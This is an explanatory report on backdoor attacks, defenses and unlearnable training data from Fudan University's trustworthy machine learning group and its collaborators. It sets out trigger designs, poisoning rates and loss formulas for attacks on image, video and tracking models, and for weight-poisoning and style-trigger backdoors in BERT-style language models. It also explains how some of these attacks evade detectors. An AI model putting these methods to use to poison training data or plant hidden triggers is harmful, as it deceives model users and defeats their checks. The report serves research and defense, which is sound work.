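# Backdoor defenses and unlearnable training data from Fudan University's trustworthy machine learning group

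## Poisoned training data, its two uses, and who did this research

Data poisoning means deliberately altering the data used to train a machine learning model. Researchers study it mostly on image classifiers, and it has two nearly opposite uses. In a backdoor attack, an attacker alters the training data, or the model itself, so that the model behaves normally except when a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. In the other use, data owners add faint noise to their data before publishing it, so that anyone who trains a model on it gains little. The altered samples are called unlearnable examples. Xingjun Ma and Yu-Gang Jiang, computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai, have worked on backdoor attacks, defenses against them, and unlearnable examples with collaborators in China, Australia and elsewhere.

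### How a classifier learns, and what a shortcut is

An image classifier is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. It takes the pixels of an image and returns a probability for each class, and the class with the highest probability is its answer. To set the parameters, a trainer needs images with their correct labels and a loss function, which measures how far the prediction for an image lies from its label. As Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg write in *BadNets* (2017), training looks for the parameters

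Θ* = arg min over Θ of Σᵢ L(F_Θ(xᵢ), zᵢ)

where xᵢ is a training image, zᵢ its label, F_Θ the network and L the loss. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so trainers lower the sum step by step and then check accuracy on images they have held back.

Any feature that correlates with the label will lower the loss, including a shortcut, which predicts the training label easily but has nothing to do with the real task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects examples. Networks that recognize cows on pasture fail on cows at the beach, because grass was a good enough predictor in training. A pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training set but poorly on those from new hospitals, because it had learned to tell the hospitals apart, for example by a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with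 how common pneumonia was at each.

In their toy experiment, stars in the training images always sat at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small fully connected network classified new images with this layout almost perfectly, but dropped to random guessing once stars and moons could appear in the other corners. It had learned position and ignored shape, although either was enough to classify the training images.

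A natural shortcut, such as the grass, can go unnoticed in an ordinary test because it appears in the test photographs too. Someone who poisons data adds a shortcut deliberately and chooses where it appears. A backdoor attacker adds it to a few training images and later to any input they want the model to misclassify. The victim's test images do not contain it, so the test results look normal. A data owner who makes unlearnable examples adds the shortcut to every image they publish and expects it to be missing from the images the trained model will be used on. A model that has learned only the shortcut fails on those images.

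### A BadNets attack on CIFAR-10

Gu and colleagues tried their attack on handwritten digits and on street signs, where a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign could serve as the trigger. Defense papers usually start from a later version of the attack on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small color training photographs in ten classes. *Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021), which repairs backdoored models by matching their internal attention to that of a finetuned copy, describes this version in full.

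The attacker takes 5,000 of the 50,000 training images and overwrites the bottom right corner of each with a trigger, a 3×3 checkerboard of gray and white pixels. The attacker then relabels all 5,000 as the target class, here class 0 (airplanes in CIFAR-10). The poisoning rate, the share of the training set that the attacker has altered, is 10%. The victim trains on the full training set in the usual way.

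Li and colleagues measured a clean accuracy (accuracy on ordinary test images) of 85.65%. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the percentage of test images stamped with the checkerboard that the model assigns to the target class. It was 100%, although the patch covers only 9 of an image's 1,024 pixels. A defender wants to lower the ASR without reducing clean accuracy. The ASR need not reach zero, since any classifier will mistake a few images for airplanes even without the trigger.

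The poisoned model is slightly less accurate than a clean one. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) trained the same type of network on unaltered CIFAR-10 and reached 89.12% accuracy, compared with 85.43% when the data was poisoned with BadNets. Someone with a clean model for comparison would notice the gap of almost four points, but a victim who has only the poisoned dataset has no such model.

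A tenth of the data can do this even though the other nine tenths are clean, because practically none of the clean images has a checkerboard in the corner. The network can therefore tie the checkerboard to class 0 without raising the loss on any of them. The stamped images also have far more in common with one another than clean images do, because they all carry the same patch even though their real contents vary.

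Attacks can succeed with much less than 10% of the training data poisoned. Li and colleagues found that four of six attacks still came close to 100% ASR at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, which is 250 images, and that some strong attacks worked with 50 or 100. Clean-label attacks, which alter training images but leave their correct labels in place, were weaker. At a rate of 1%, BadNets kept an ASR of 99.52%, while the ASRs of two clean-label attacks fell to 62.13% and 54.39%.

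Attackers accept that loss for the sake of stealth. Anyone who inspects the data can see that a frog labeled "airplane" is mislabeled, as Zhao, Ma and colleagues point out in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2020), whereas a stamped airplane labeled "airplane" is correctly labeled. But the network can learn that label from the airplane itself, so it relies less on the patch. Poisoning rates for clean-label attacks are also easy to misread. Zhao and colleagues poisoned 30% of the target class, which is a fraction of a percent of the whole dataset if it has a hundred classes.

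### The standard test attacks

Eight attacks recur in tests of defenses. They differ mainly in the trigger and in whether the attacker changes labels.

| Attack | Trigger | Labels of the poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | A small fixed patch, such as a checkerboard in a corner | Changed to the target class |
| Trojan | A small square computed backwards from the last layer of a trained network | Changed to the target class |
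| Blend | A random pattern mixed faintly into the whole image | Changed to the target class |
| SIG | A pattern of sinusoidal stripes over the whole image | Left correct |
| CL | A corner patch on target-class images whose real content adversarial noise has obscured | Left correct |
| Dynamic | A pattern that a generator network makes afresh for each image | Changed to the target class |
| WaNet | A warp of the whole image, too slight to notice | Changed to the target class |
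| Input-Aware | A visible local pattern that differs from image to image | Changed to the target class |

In *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of attacks and defenses, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) class WaNet and Input-Aware as attacks in which the attacker controls the training process as well as the data, and so can tune the trigger and model together. "Dynamic" is largely another name for Input-Aware, since Li and colleagues cite the Input-Aware paper as its source. But they used that paper's ready-made trigger generator to poison a dataset and then trained on the dataset normally, which turns the attack into plain data poisoning. A result against "Dynamic" in one paper therefore does not carry over directly to "Input-Aware" in another.

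### Three kinds of defender, and the data owner

A defender who has downloaded or bought a finished model cannot choose its training data and can only repair the model, which is called purification. In the attention distillation paper, this defender also has known clean copies of 5% of the training images, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. That is too few to train a good replacement from scratch but enough to adjust the model. This defender faces the widest range of attacks, because the model's supplier may have poisoned the data, interfered with training or edited the parameters directly.

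A company that trains its own models on outside data has more control, because it can change the training procedure and attackers cannot interfere with it. But it has no trusted information about the data. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* assumes that the defender does not know how many examples are poisoned or which ones, and wants a model as good as one trained on clean data. Its method isolates the examples that a network fits fastest, then trains the network to forget them. This forgetting step is called backdoor unlearning because it trains the model to lose the link between the trigger and the target class. It is unrelated to unlearnable examples.

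Other defenders only filter the dataset, removing the samples they identify as poisoned and passing on the rest. A filter that misses a few hundred poisoned samples may achieve nothing, while one that removes too much discards good data, which is especially wasteful if the dataset was clean to begin with. Wu and colleagues sort defenses by stage in much this way and add a fourth stage, screening inputs to a model already in use. The stages overlap somewhat, since they also list the training loss that anti-backdoor learning relies on as a signal for filters.

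*Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) is about data owners, specifically people whose photographs end up in training sets without their consent. They can alter their own pictures before uploading them, but cannot see the rest of the dataset, influence training, or change the pictures afterwards. The alterations must also be too small to spoil a profile picture. Huang and colleagues set the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any pixel, at 8/255.

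Huang and colleagues' solution is error-minimizing noise, optimized to make the training loss small so that a model has little left to learn from the image. The model should learn to map the noise, rather than the images, to the labels, and *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) therefore treats unlearnable examples as a kind of shortcut. The data owner wants accuracy on clean data to collapse, so an ordinary backdoor, which leaves that accuracy intact, would be no use. When Huang and colleagues added the noise to all of CIFAR-10's training images, a standard network's accuracy on normal test images fell from about 95% to about 20%.

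Huang and colleagues call the data owner the "defender", although the owner poisons the data. The opponent is whoever trains the model.

### Why old attacks are not enough

Every defense relies on some regularity in the attacks its designers have seen, such as where a backdoored network's attention is concentrated or how quickly it fits the poisoned examples. An attacker who knows the defense can design an adaptive attack to try to break that regularity. This is a harder test than the eight attacks above, because good results against those mostly show how a defense performs against attackers who don't know about it. Wu and colleagues describe the field as a rapid arms race in which new methods soon lose to adaptive ones, and they complain that researchers often test new methods against few earlier ones, on few models and datasets.

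The two defense papers from 2021 show how far such testing went at the time. To test attention distillation, Li and colleagues moved the BadNets patch from the corner to the center of the image, where the photographed object usually is, so that the trigger would shift the network's attention less. They also tried fainter versions of the patch. Their repair still brought the ASR to 5.83% or lower, while ordinary finetuning left it at 90.77% for the patch at full contrast. The result is encouraging, but the test was mild, because the imagined attacker only moves and fades a patch and does not optimize anything against the defense. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* concedes that an attacker might evade its threshold by keeping the loss on poisoned examples high. It reports no known way of doing this without control over training, and leaves the question to future work.

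With unlearnable examples, the trainer can adapt after the owner has published the data. The owner cannot recall a photograph once it is online, so the noise has to withstand every training method invented later.

### Who did the research

Only part of this work comes from Fudan, and the papers' title pages show fairly precisely which part. The 2020 video paper was a collaboration between Shihao Zhao, Jingjing Chen and Jiang at Fudan and Ma, Xiang Zheng and James Bailey at the University of Melbourne. Ma and Jiang were the corresponding authors.

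The two backdoor defenses of 2021 and *Unlearnable Examples* have no Fudan authors. Yige Li, the first author of both defenses, and Xixiang Lyu were at Xidian University, and Ma was at Deakin University in Australia. The other defense authors worked at the University of Illinois, at Ant Group and later Sony AI, and at Melbourne and later Copenhagen. *Unlearnable Examples* came from Hanxun Huang, Sarah Erfani and Bailey at Melbourne, Ma at Deakin and Yisen Wang at Peking University.

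Ma earned a doctorate at Melbourne, spent two years as a postdoctoral fellow and a year and a half as a lecturer at Deakin, and then joined Fudan, where Ma was an associate professor by the mid-2020s. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* still listed Ma at Deakin in October 2021, so Ma probably moved in late 2021 or 2022. The University of Melbourne's page *Dr Daniel Ma* lists Ma as an honorary fellow.

Jiang has been at Fudan much longer. According to Fudan University's staff page *姜育刚 JIANG, Yugang*, Jiang became a professor there in 2011, was dean of computer science from 2018 to 2021 and has been a vice president of the university since December 2023. Jiang also founded the Fudan Vision and Learning Laboratory, the group Ma belongs to. Its *About Us* page lists trustworthy machine learning among its subjects.

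In the later publications on dblp's list *Xingjun Ma*, the old partnerships continue alongside the new ones. Yige Li is the first author, and Jiang the last, of a 2026 journal article on planting several triggers at once. Jiang is also the last author of papers on unlearnable noise for image segmentation (2024) and on generating such noise from text descriptions (2025). A 2025 paper on finding backdoor samples in image and caption data is not Fudan's alone, since it lists Huang, Erfani, Li, Ma and Bailey, without Jiang. A 2024 paper on unlearnable time series is not Fudan's alone either. Its first author, Yujing Jiang, is a different person from Yu-Gang Jiang.

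## Backdoor attacks on video, image and text classifiers

In 2020, Zhao and colleagues found that clean-label attacks, already the weaker kind on images, barely work on video. They designed a trigger to overcome this. To their knowledge, it was the first backdoor attack on video recognition models, which classify the action in a clip.

### Why clean-label attacks fail on video

They began with CL, the standard attack that combines a patch with adversarial noise (small changes computed to mislead a trained network). They poisoned 30% of the target class, used a patch covering 1% of the image, and repeated the attack on five datasets.

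| Dataset | What makes it harder than CIFAR-10 | ASR of the CL attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | | 78.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Many classes with few examples each | 43.7% |
| VOC2012-10 | High resolution (224×224 pixels) | 25.2% |
| UCF-10 | Video | 47.2% |
| UCF-101 | All three together | 1.1% |

UCF-101 is a collection of clips showing 101 human actions, and UCF-10 is ten of its classes. The attack clearly collapses on UCF-101, but the table doesn't show exactly how much each difficulty contributed, because the datasets differ in other ways and the video tests used a different network.

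When labels stay correct, the patch is only loosely correlated with the target class, and Zhao and colleagues argue that the network's convolutions may filter it out as irrelevant detail. The attacker also has few videos to poison, since 30% of one UCF-101 class is only about 30 clips.

### Building the trigger and weakening the clips

Zhao and colleagues' attacker has the training data and knows which architecture the victim will use, but does not control the victim's training. The attacker trains a clean network F on the data and uses it to compute a universal adversarial trigger, a single pattern that pushes clips from every other class toward the target class. The computation looks for the pattern t that minimizes

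Σᵢ L(F(x̃ᵢ), y), where x̃ᵢ = (1 − m)·xᵢ + m·t

Here xᵢ is a clip from a non-target class, y is the target class and L is the classification loss. The mask m equals 1 inside a small square at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere, so t replaces only that square, whose contents can differ from frame to frame. The optimization keeps F fixed and updates the same t across batches of clips, which is why the result works on clips in general.

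A video network doesn't associate an ordinary checkerboard with any class until it is trained on poisoned data. The optimized pattern already contains features that a network trained on this data associates with the target class, so the victim's network is less likely to ignore it.

Before adding the trigger to the target-class clips, the attacker perturbs them with adversarial noise that changes each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Zhao and colleagues tried two kinds. "Uniform" noise moves F's output toward equal probabilities for all classes. "Targeted" noise raises the loss on the clip's own class, which often makes F assign a high probability to another class, though the formula does not choose which one. With either kind, the label stays correct but the clip's content no longer supports it, so the trigger becomes the easiest way for the victim's network to predict the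 label.

### What the attack achieved

The attacked models were I3D, which applies convolutions across time as well as space, and a CNN+LSTM, which extracts features from single frames and passes them to a recurrent network. When trained on clean data, I3D reached 91.5% accuracy on UCF-101 and 63.4% on HMDB-51, a dataset of 51 actions, while the CNN+LSTM reached 76.6% and 45.3%. Poisoning the training data caused no obvious drop in accuracy on clean videos.

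The attack success rate (ASR) against I3D on UCF-101 ranged from 70.2% to 91.3% across ten target classes, with a trigger of 20×20 pixels (about 0.8% of the frame) and 30% of the target class poisoned. The CL attack's ASR never exceeded 3.8%. The ASR was still 61.2% with a 16×16 trigger and reached 93.7% with a 28×28 trigger, though larger triggers are easier to see.

Zhao and colleagues then varied the trigger and the noise separately. Each cell below gives the ASR on UCF-101 and then on HMDB-51.

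| Trigger | No noise | Targeted noise | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 1.4% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Random pattern, new in each frame | 2.2% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 4.1% | 1.7% / 0.0% |
| Universal adversarial trigger | 61.1% / 69.2% | 82.2% / 81.0% | 76.9% / 81.7% |

The optimized trigger does most of the work. Noise adds 12 to 21 points to it and almost nothing to the other two.

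These figures may overstate the effect of poisoning. The attacker optimized the trigger to fool a clean network, so a second clean network might also mistake some triggered clips for the target class. The right control is the ASR of the same trigger on a model trained only on clean data. One result suggests that the trigger depends on resembling the target class. The ASR stayed above 60% when the attacker poisoned 20% to 70% of that class, but fell to nearly zero at 100%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that without clean clips of the class, a network learns almost none of the class's original features and relies on other cues that stand out more than the trigger.

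The attack was weaker against video models that also take optical flow, a computed map of the motion between frames, as a second input. With 70% of the target class poisoned, the ASR was 68.5% for the pixel network, 15.2% for the flow network, and 54.7% for the two combined. The attacker had optimized the trigger for pixels, and little of its effect carried over to the optical flow.

### How the detectors fared

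Data augmentation, the routine cropping, rotating and resampling of training clips, lowered the ASR from 82.2% to 56.3%.

Spectral Signatures, a filter that removes training samples whose internal features are outliers within their class, did much better. It caught 28 of the 30 poisoned clips in the target class, and 29 of 30 when they carried the trigger without the noise. It caught only 12 when they carried the noise alone, so it was evidently detecting the trigger. Zhao and colleagues reply that their attack keeps an ASR above 40% with less than 1% of the data poisoned. This is a weak reply because all 30 clips make up only 0.3% of UCF-101, and the filter missed only two of them. They did not report the ASR of a model trained on the filtered data.

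Neural Cleanse, which inspects a trained model, missed the backdoor. For each class, it reconstructs the smallest pattern that sends other inputs to that class, and it flags the model if one class needs an unusually small pattern. According to Zhao and colleagues, the reconstructed patterns had much the same effect on the network's features as their trigger, so the target class did not stand out. Defenders therefore have a good chance against this attack if they have the training set, but may have none if they have only the model, at least with Neural Cleanse.

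### Making a tracker lose its object

The 2020 attack needs the trigger in every frame of a clip. *Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) defeats object trackers with the trigger in only one or a few frames. Li and Zhong were at Tsinghua University, and their coauthor Ma was by then at Fudan.

A tracker receives an object marked in the first frame and finds it in each later frame by comparing that template with a search region. Tracking has no target class, so the attacker wants the tracker to lose the object. This attacker is stronger than the one in the video attack because they fully control training, and they release the finished model for others to download.

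Li and colleagues first tried flipping the training labels that tell the tracker whether a candidate box contains the object. This worked on an older tracker, SiamFC, but barely affected the newer SiamFC++, whose internal features for triggered and clean frames stayed close together. They therefore attacked the features directly, by maximizing

L_f(x, z) = ‖b(x) − b(G(x))‖₁ + ‖b(z) − b(G(z))‖₁

where x is the search region, z the template, G the operation that adds the trigger, and b the part of the network that extracts features. Training alternates between raising this feature loss on a tenth of the data and lowering the normal tracking loss on clean frames.

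The trackers' AUC scores measure the overlap between predicted and true boxes. On the OTB100 videos, the backdoored SiamFC++ scored 62.73% without the trigger, 18.78% when a trigger covering 1% of the search area appeared in only the first frame, and 10.65% when the trigger appeared in the first tenth of the frames. An unpoisoned SiamFC++ still scored 59.79% with the one-frame trigger, so in this case the drop clearly comes from the backdoor.

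The attack also worked with a printed trigger stuck to an iPad and to a person. After finetuning on 5% or 10% of clean samples, the gap in precision between clean and triggered videos was still more than 40 points. But on another tracker, SiamRPN++, the backdoor reduced the clean AUC from 63.18% to 55.72% on OTB100 and from 67.38% to 54.20% on GOT10K. A user who compared the model with published scores would have reason to be suspicious.

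*Poison-Only and Targeted Backdoor Attack Against Visual Object Tracking* (Gu, Shao and colleagues, 2025) later presented an attack that does not require control of training. The attacker only poisons data, and can steer the predicted box or change its size.

### Is the 2020 video attack still a baseline?

Later work has narrowed the claim that image backdoors fail on video. In *Look, Listen, and Attack* (2023), image triggers copied onto every frame reached high ASRs on UCF-101, HMDB-51 and Kinetics-Sounds. On UCF-101 they also worked against networks other than I3D. Natural-looking glitches, such as a lag of two or three frames, worked as triggers too. The image-trigger attacks change the labels of the poisoned clips, so their success is compatible with the failure of clean-label attacks. The difficulty seems to come more from keeping the correct labels than from video itself.

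Others made video triggers harder to see. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Video Based Action Recognition*, spread an imperceptible trigger across the frames by altering the video in a transformed domain instead of painting a square on it. *Towards Physical World Backdoor Attacks against Skeleton Action Recognition* (2024) uses a movement such as a nod as the trigger. Its clean-label version applies the earlier idea of weakening the poisoned samples, adding slight adversarial noise to target-class recordings so that the model relies on the movement.

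By 2025 the Fudan and Melbourne attack was still a standard reference but less of a standard baseline. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) uses it as the example of a clean-label video backdoor. However, *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (2025) uses four image attacks as baselines, including BadNets, Blend and WaNet, and applies them to video frames.

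Much of the newest work concerns models that generate video, so it is not directly comparable to attacks on action labels. *BadVideo* (2025) attacks text-to-video generation and hides the attacker's content in changes over time, which moderation systems miss if they only check single frames. *BadDreamer* (2026) attacks models that predict future driving scenes. In *BadAction* (2026), the trigger is a pattern in the user's control inputs, after which the generated video freezes and stops responding to further commands.

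### Reflections as triggers

An optimized square is effective but looks odd. *Reflection Backdoor* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a trigger that is common in photographs, the reflection in a pane of glass. The paper has no Fudan authors. Yunfei Liu and Feng Lu were at Beihang University, Ma at Deakin and Bailey at Melbourne.

The poisoned image is x_adv = x + x_R ⊗ k, where x is a photograph from the target class, x_R is another picture, and the kernel k describes how the glass and camera alter the reflection. The kernel only dims a reflected scene that is in focus, but blurs one that is out of focus. Thick glass reflects twice, so k produces two shifted copies, called a ghost image. A random mixture of the three reflection types gave the highest attack success rate.

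Some pictures work better than others as reflections, so Liu and colleagues selected theirs from 5,000 photographs in a public dataset. They repeatedly trained a model with 200 of the photographs as triggers, scored each one by how many validation images it made the model assign to the target class, and kept the best. They ran this selection only once, on German traffic signs, and reused the chosen pictures in all other experiments. Their trigger is a set of reflections rather than the single pattern used in most attacks.

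They tested the attack on three traffic-sign datasets, one face dataset and a 12-class subset of ImageNet, poisoning 20% of the target class in each, or 0.57% to 3.27% of the full dataset. Its attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 75.16% to 91.70%, compared with 46.25% to 78.67% for CL and 51.89% to 73.26% for SIG. On faces it beat CL by less than three percentage points. BadNets reached only 11.40% to 42.86%, far below its usual results, probably because its patch was also added only to target-class images in these tests.

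The reflections also withstood defenses better than the other clean-label triggers. Finetuning cut CL's attack success rate (ASR) from 78.3% to 20% after one pass through the clean data, while the reflection backdoor's ASR stayed above 60% after 15 passes. This was a mild test, since Liu and colleagues retrained only the network's last layer. Neural Cleanse did not detect the reflection backdoor. Even when the defender knew the trigger was a reflection and used reflection-removal software, the ASR fell only from 91.67% to 85.01%, whereas denoising the images cut CL's ASR from 78.03% to 18.18%.

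### A backdoor that catches model thieves

In *HoneypotNet* (2025), Yixu Wang, Ma and colleagues at Fudan, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Tsinghua use a universal adversarial trigger to defend against model extraction, in which a thief sends many images to a paid classification service and trains a substitute model on the answers. The service's owner cannot alter the thief's images or tell the thief's queries from those of honest customers, but can alter the answers.

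The owner replaces the model's last layer with a "honeypot layer" and tunes it in a loop. A small shadow model first plays the thief, learning from the layer's answers. The owner then computes a pattern δ that sends the shadow model's predictions to a target class. Finally the owner adjusts the honeypot layer H to minimize

L(H(x), F(x)) + L(H(x + δ), y_target)

The first term keeps the model's outputs close to those of the original model F, and the second makes it share the shadow model's vulnerability to δ. The thief never receives an image containing δ, but the substitute learns the vulnerability along with the task from the probabilities the service returns for ordinary images.

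With 30,000 queries, the attack success rate on the stolen models ranged from 56.99% to 92.35% across five extraction methods and four datasets. On CIFAR-10, a model stolen with one of the methods had a clean accuracy of 82.28%, compared with 82.96% when the service was undefended, so the thief would hardly notice the difference. The attack also worked when the service returned only the top label. The success rate was lower when the thief used some other architectures, falling to 51.68% with a DenseNet121 on CIFAR-10.

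An owner can use δ to test whether a suspect model is stolen, or to make it fail. But on CIFAR-10, triggers larger than 6×6 pixels also began to fool the original model, which has no backdoor, so a test with a large trigger might wrongly flag an innocent model as stolen. Anyone who discovered δ could also use it to attack the deployed service, because the service answers through the honeypot layer.

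Two defenses that Ma had helped design failed to stop this backdoor on CIFAR-10. Cognitive Distillation, which looks for unusually small image patterns that determine a prediction, found almost no difference between clean and triggered images. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning, which removes neurons it links to a backdoor, left the ASR high whether it used 500 or 1,000 clean samples. Wang and colleagues attribute both failures to the trigger blending into the model's normal decision boundaries, which leaves little abnormal behavior to detect.

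### Text classifiers

Two other Fudan groups, neither including Ma or Jiang, attacked text models. In *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021), Li, Song and colleagues, all from Fudan's computer science school, studied attackers who publish a poisoned copy of a pretrained language model such as BERT. Users then finetune the copy on their own clean data, which tends to erase the backdoor.

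Finetuning mostly changes the upper layers of such a model. Earlier attacks computed their training loss from the last layer's output, so they put the backdoor in the layers that finetuning would overwrite. Li and colleagues instead attached the same small classifier to every layer and trained each layer to give the target class for triggered text and the correct class for clean text. This put the backdoor into the lower layers as well.

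They tested it on SST-2, a set of movie review sentences averaging ten words. After finetuning at a learning rate of 1e-4, the attack success rate (ASR) was 56.5%, compared with 18.0% for RIPPLe, an earlier attack designed to survive finetuning, and 8.9% for a clean model. The advantage depends on that high learning rate. BERT users normally choose rates between 2e-5 and 5e-5, and at 2e-5 all the attacks worked. The attack was weak on IMDB reviews, which average 230 words. A model poisoned with SST-2 data had an ASR of 15.0% on these reviews with one trigger in the text and 55.7% with ten.

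A defender can find a single-word trigger by trying every word in the vocabulary. To make this search far larger, Li and colleagues used pairs of meaningless word fragments and trained the model to ignore either fragment alone. Using a pair lowered the attack success rate by two points on SST-2 but raised it from 81.2% to 91.2% on one spam dataset.

A reader can still see odd fragments. Pan, Zhang and colleagues, also all at Fudan, used writing style as the trigger in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack on NLP Models via Linguistic Style Manipulation* (2022). A style-transfer model rewrites each sentence in the chosen style while largely keeping its meaning, so no particular word reveals the attack. They tested three styles on five model architectures and three security-related tasks, and report that the attack withstood three possible countermeasures.

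Success rates for style triggers need the same control as those for the optimized video trigger. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) concluded that the trigger was not the main source of the high ASRs of attacks based on style or sentence structure. Rewriting a sentence can by itself cause a misclassification, so a fair score would subtract the errors that a clean model makes on the same rewritten text. Style triggers nevertheless remain a problem. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a detector for them in *CLIBE*, and Wei and colleagues (2026) applied them to large language models in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*.

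## Removing a backdoor by neural attention distillation

The simplest way to remove a backdoor from a model is finetuning, which continues training on the few clean images the defender has. But those images never contain the trigger, so the training doesn't directly penalize the backdoor, which often survives. Neural attention distillation (NAD), which Li and colleagues published in 2021, finetunes a copy of the model and then uses the copy to guide the finetuning of the original.

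### The procedure

In distillation, one network (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher), which is normally larger or better trained. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Paying More Attention to Attention*, trained the student to imitate the teacher's attention maps, which show where in an image a network responds most strongly. NAD uses the same kind of map, but its teacher is only a copy of the backdoored network that the defender has finetuned.

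The defender finetunes a copy of the backdoored model on the 5% of clean training images for ten epochs (passes through the data), then freezes it as the teacher. The original backdoored model is the student.

Li and colleagues used WRN-16-1, a small residual network whose layers form three groups. Each group outputs a stack of grids called channels, and each channel responds to some feature at every position in the image. The attention map adds up the squared responses at each position:

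A(h, w) = Σᵢ |Fᵢ(h, w)|²

Here Fᵢ(h, w) is the activation of channel i at row h and column w. Dividing a map by its length ‖A‖₂, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, removes differences in overall strength and leaves only the way the attention is distributed. If T_l and S_l are the teacher's and student's maps after group l, the distance between them is

D_l = ‖ T_l/‖T_l‖₂ − S_l/‖S_l‖₂ ‖₂

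The student then trains for up to ten epochs on the same clean images to minimize the average of

CE(x, y) + β·(D₁ + D₂ + D₃)

CE is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which keeps the student accurate. The number β sets how much the maps count.

Suppose a layer has two channels on a 2×2 grid, and the input is an image with a trigger in the bottom right corner. Channel 1 responds to the photographed object and channel 2 to the trigger. Finetuning has weakened the teacher's response to the trigger from 4 to 1.

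| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, channel 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Student, channel 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Student's map | 4 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| Student's map, normalized | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| Teacher, channel 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Teacher, channel 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Teacher's map | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Teacher's map, normalized | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

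The distance between the normalized maps is 1.03 out of a possible 1.41. Squaring makes the trigger stand out, since a response twice as strong as the object's counts four times as much.

### Why summed maps work better than raw activations

The defender cannot compute this distance because they do not have the trigger. Channel 2 barely activates on clean images in either network, so it is not obvious why matching attention maps on such images should remove a backdoor.

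Li and colleagues offer two reasons. First, the trigger's effect may be scattered over many channels, and summing over the channels combines it. Second, a map mixes the backdoor's channels with the normal ones, so correcting the map changes the backdoor's channels even when clean images barely activate them. The formula only partly supports the second reason. The derivative of A(h, w) with respect to Fᵢ(h, w) is 2Fᵢ(h, w), so a weakly active channel receives a small correction through the map and an inactive one receives none.

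When the student matched the teacher's raw activations channel by channel, the ASR of BadNets was still 98.44%, compared with 3.81% when it matched attention maps. (The main results give 4.77% for the same attack.) Plain finetuning had already reduced the ASR to 17.18%, so matching raw activations was worse than finetuning alone. A likely reason is that the two networks behave much alike on clean images, so a loss that ties every channel to the teacher's value discourages any change in the student. The student that matched raw activations also had slightly higher clean accuracy than the one that matched attention maps, 82.66% against 81.85%, which fits this explanation. The comparison covers only one attack.

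Li and colleagues also tried other ways of building the attention map. After five epochs, the ASR of BadNets was 4.21% with summed squares and 4.60% with averaged squares, but 6.89% with summed absolute values and 12.28% with averaged absolute values. Under the paper's formulas, summing and averaging should give identical results, because normalization cancels the division by the number of channels. The gap of more than five points between the two absolute-value results must therefore come from chance or from some detail outside the formulas. Differences of a few points elsewhere in the paper may not be meaningful either.

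In the same test, one epoch with summed squares cut the ASR to 1.36% but also lowered clean accuracy from 85.86% to 47.25%. By the fifth epoch, clean accuracy had recovered to 81.55%. Training for much longer is harmful because the student begins to copy what remains of the backdoor in the teacher, so Li and colleagues recommend stopping once accuracy on held-out images levels off. Repeating the whole procedure did not help and sometimes raised the ASR by two percentage points.

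The defender can also train the teacher from scratch on the 5% of clean data instead of finetuning a copy. Distilling from this teacher also removed the BadNets backdoor, with an ASR of 4.55%. But the teacher was only 61.21% accurate, and the repaired student's accuracy fell to 74.53%.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs

Li and colleagues compared NAD with three other repairs, giving each the same 5% of clean data. Fine-pruning removes neurons that contribute little on clean images, then finetunes the rest. Mode connectivity repair (MCR) trains a path of models between two endpoints and picks one partway along it. The team tested the reflection attack on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, and the other five attacks on CIFAR-10. All rows except the last show ASRs in percent.

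| Attack | No defense | Finetuning | Fine-pruning | MCR | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 17.18 | 99.73 | 4.65 | 4.77 |
| Trojan | 100 | 71.76 | 41.00 | 41.25 | 19.63 |
| Blend | 99.97 | 36.60 | 93.62 | 64.33 | 4.04 |
| CL | 99.21 | 75.08 | 29.88 | 32.95 | 9.18 |
| SIG | 99.91 | 9.18 | 74.26 | 1.62 | 2.52 |
| Reflection | 95.16 | 14.38 | 63.49 | 8.76 | 3.18 |
| Average | 99.04 | 37.36 | 67.00 | 25.59 | 7.22 |
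| Average clean accuracy | 83.50 | 80.61 | 80.50 | 79.81 | 80.83 |

NAD lowered clean accuracy by 2.66 points, slightly less than the other repairs did. It was the only repair that worked reasonably well against all six attacks, although the Trojan trigger still succeeded on about one image in five afterward. The comparison with fine-pruning may be unfair. Li and colleagues suspect that pruning failed because the last convolutional layer of WRN-16-1 has so few neurons that normal and backdoor functions share them.

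NAD also reduced the attack success rate of a BadNets variant with no single target class from 79% to 9.7%. In this variant, the trigger makes the model assign each image to the class after its true one.

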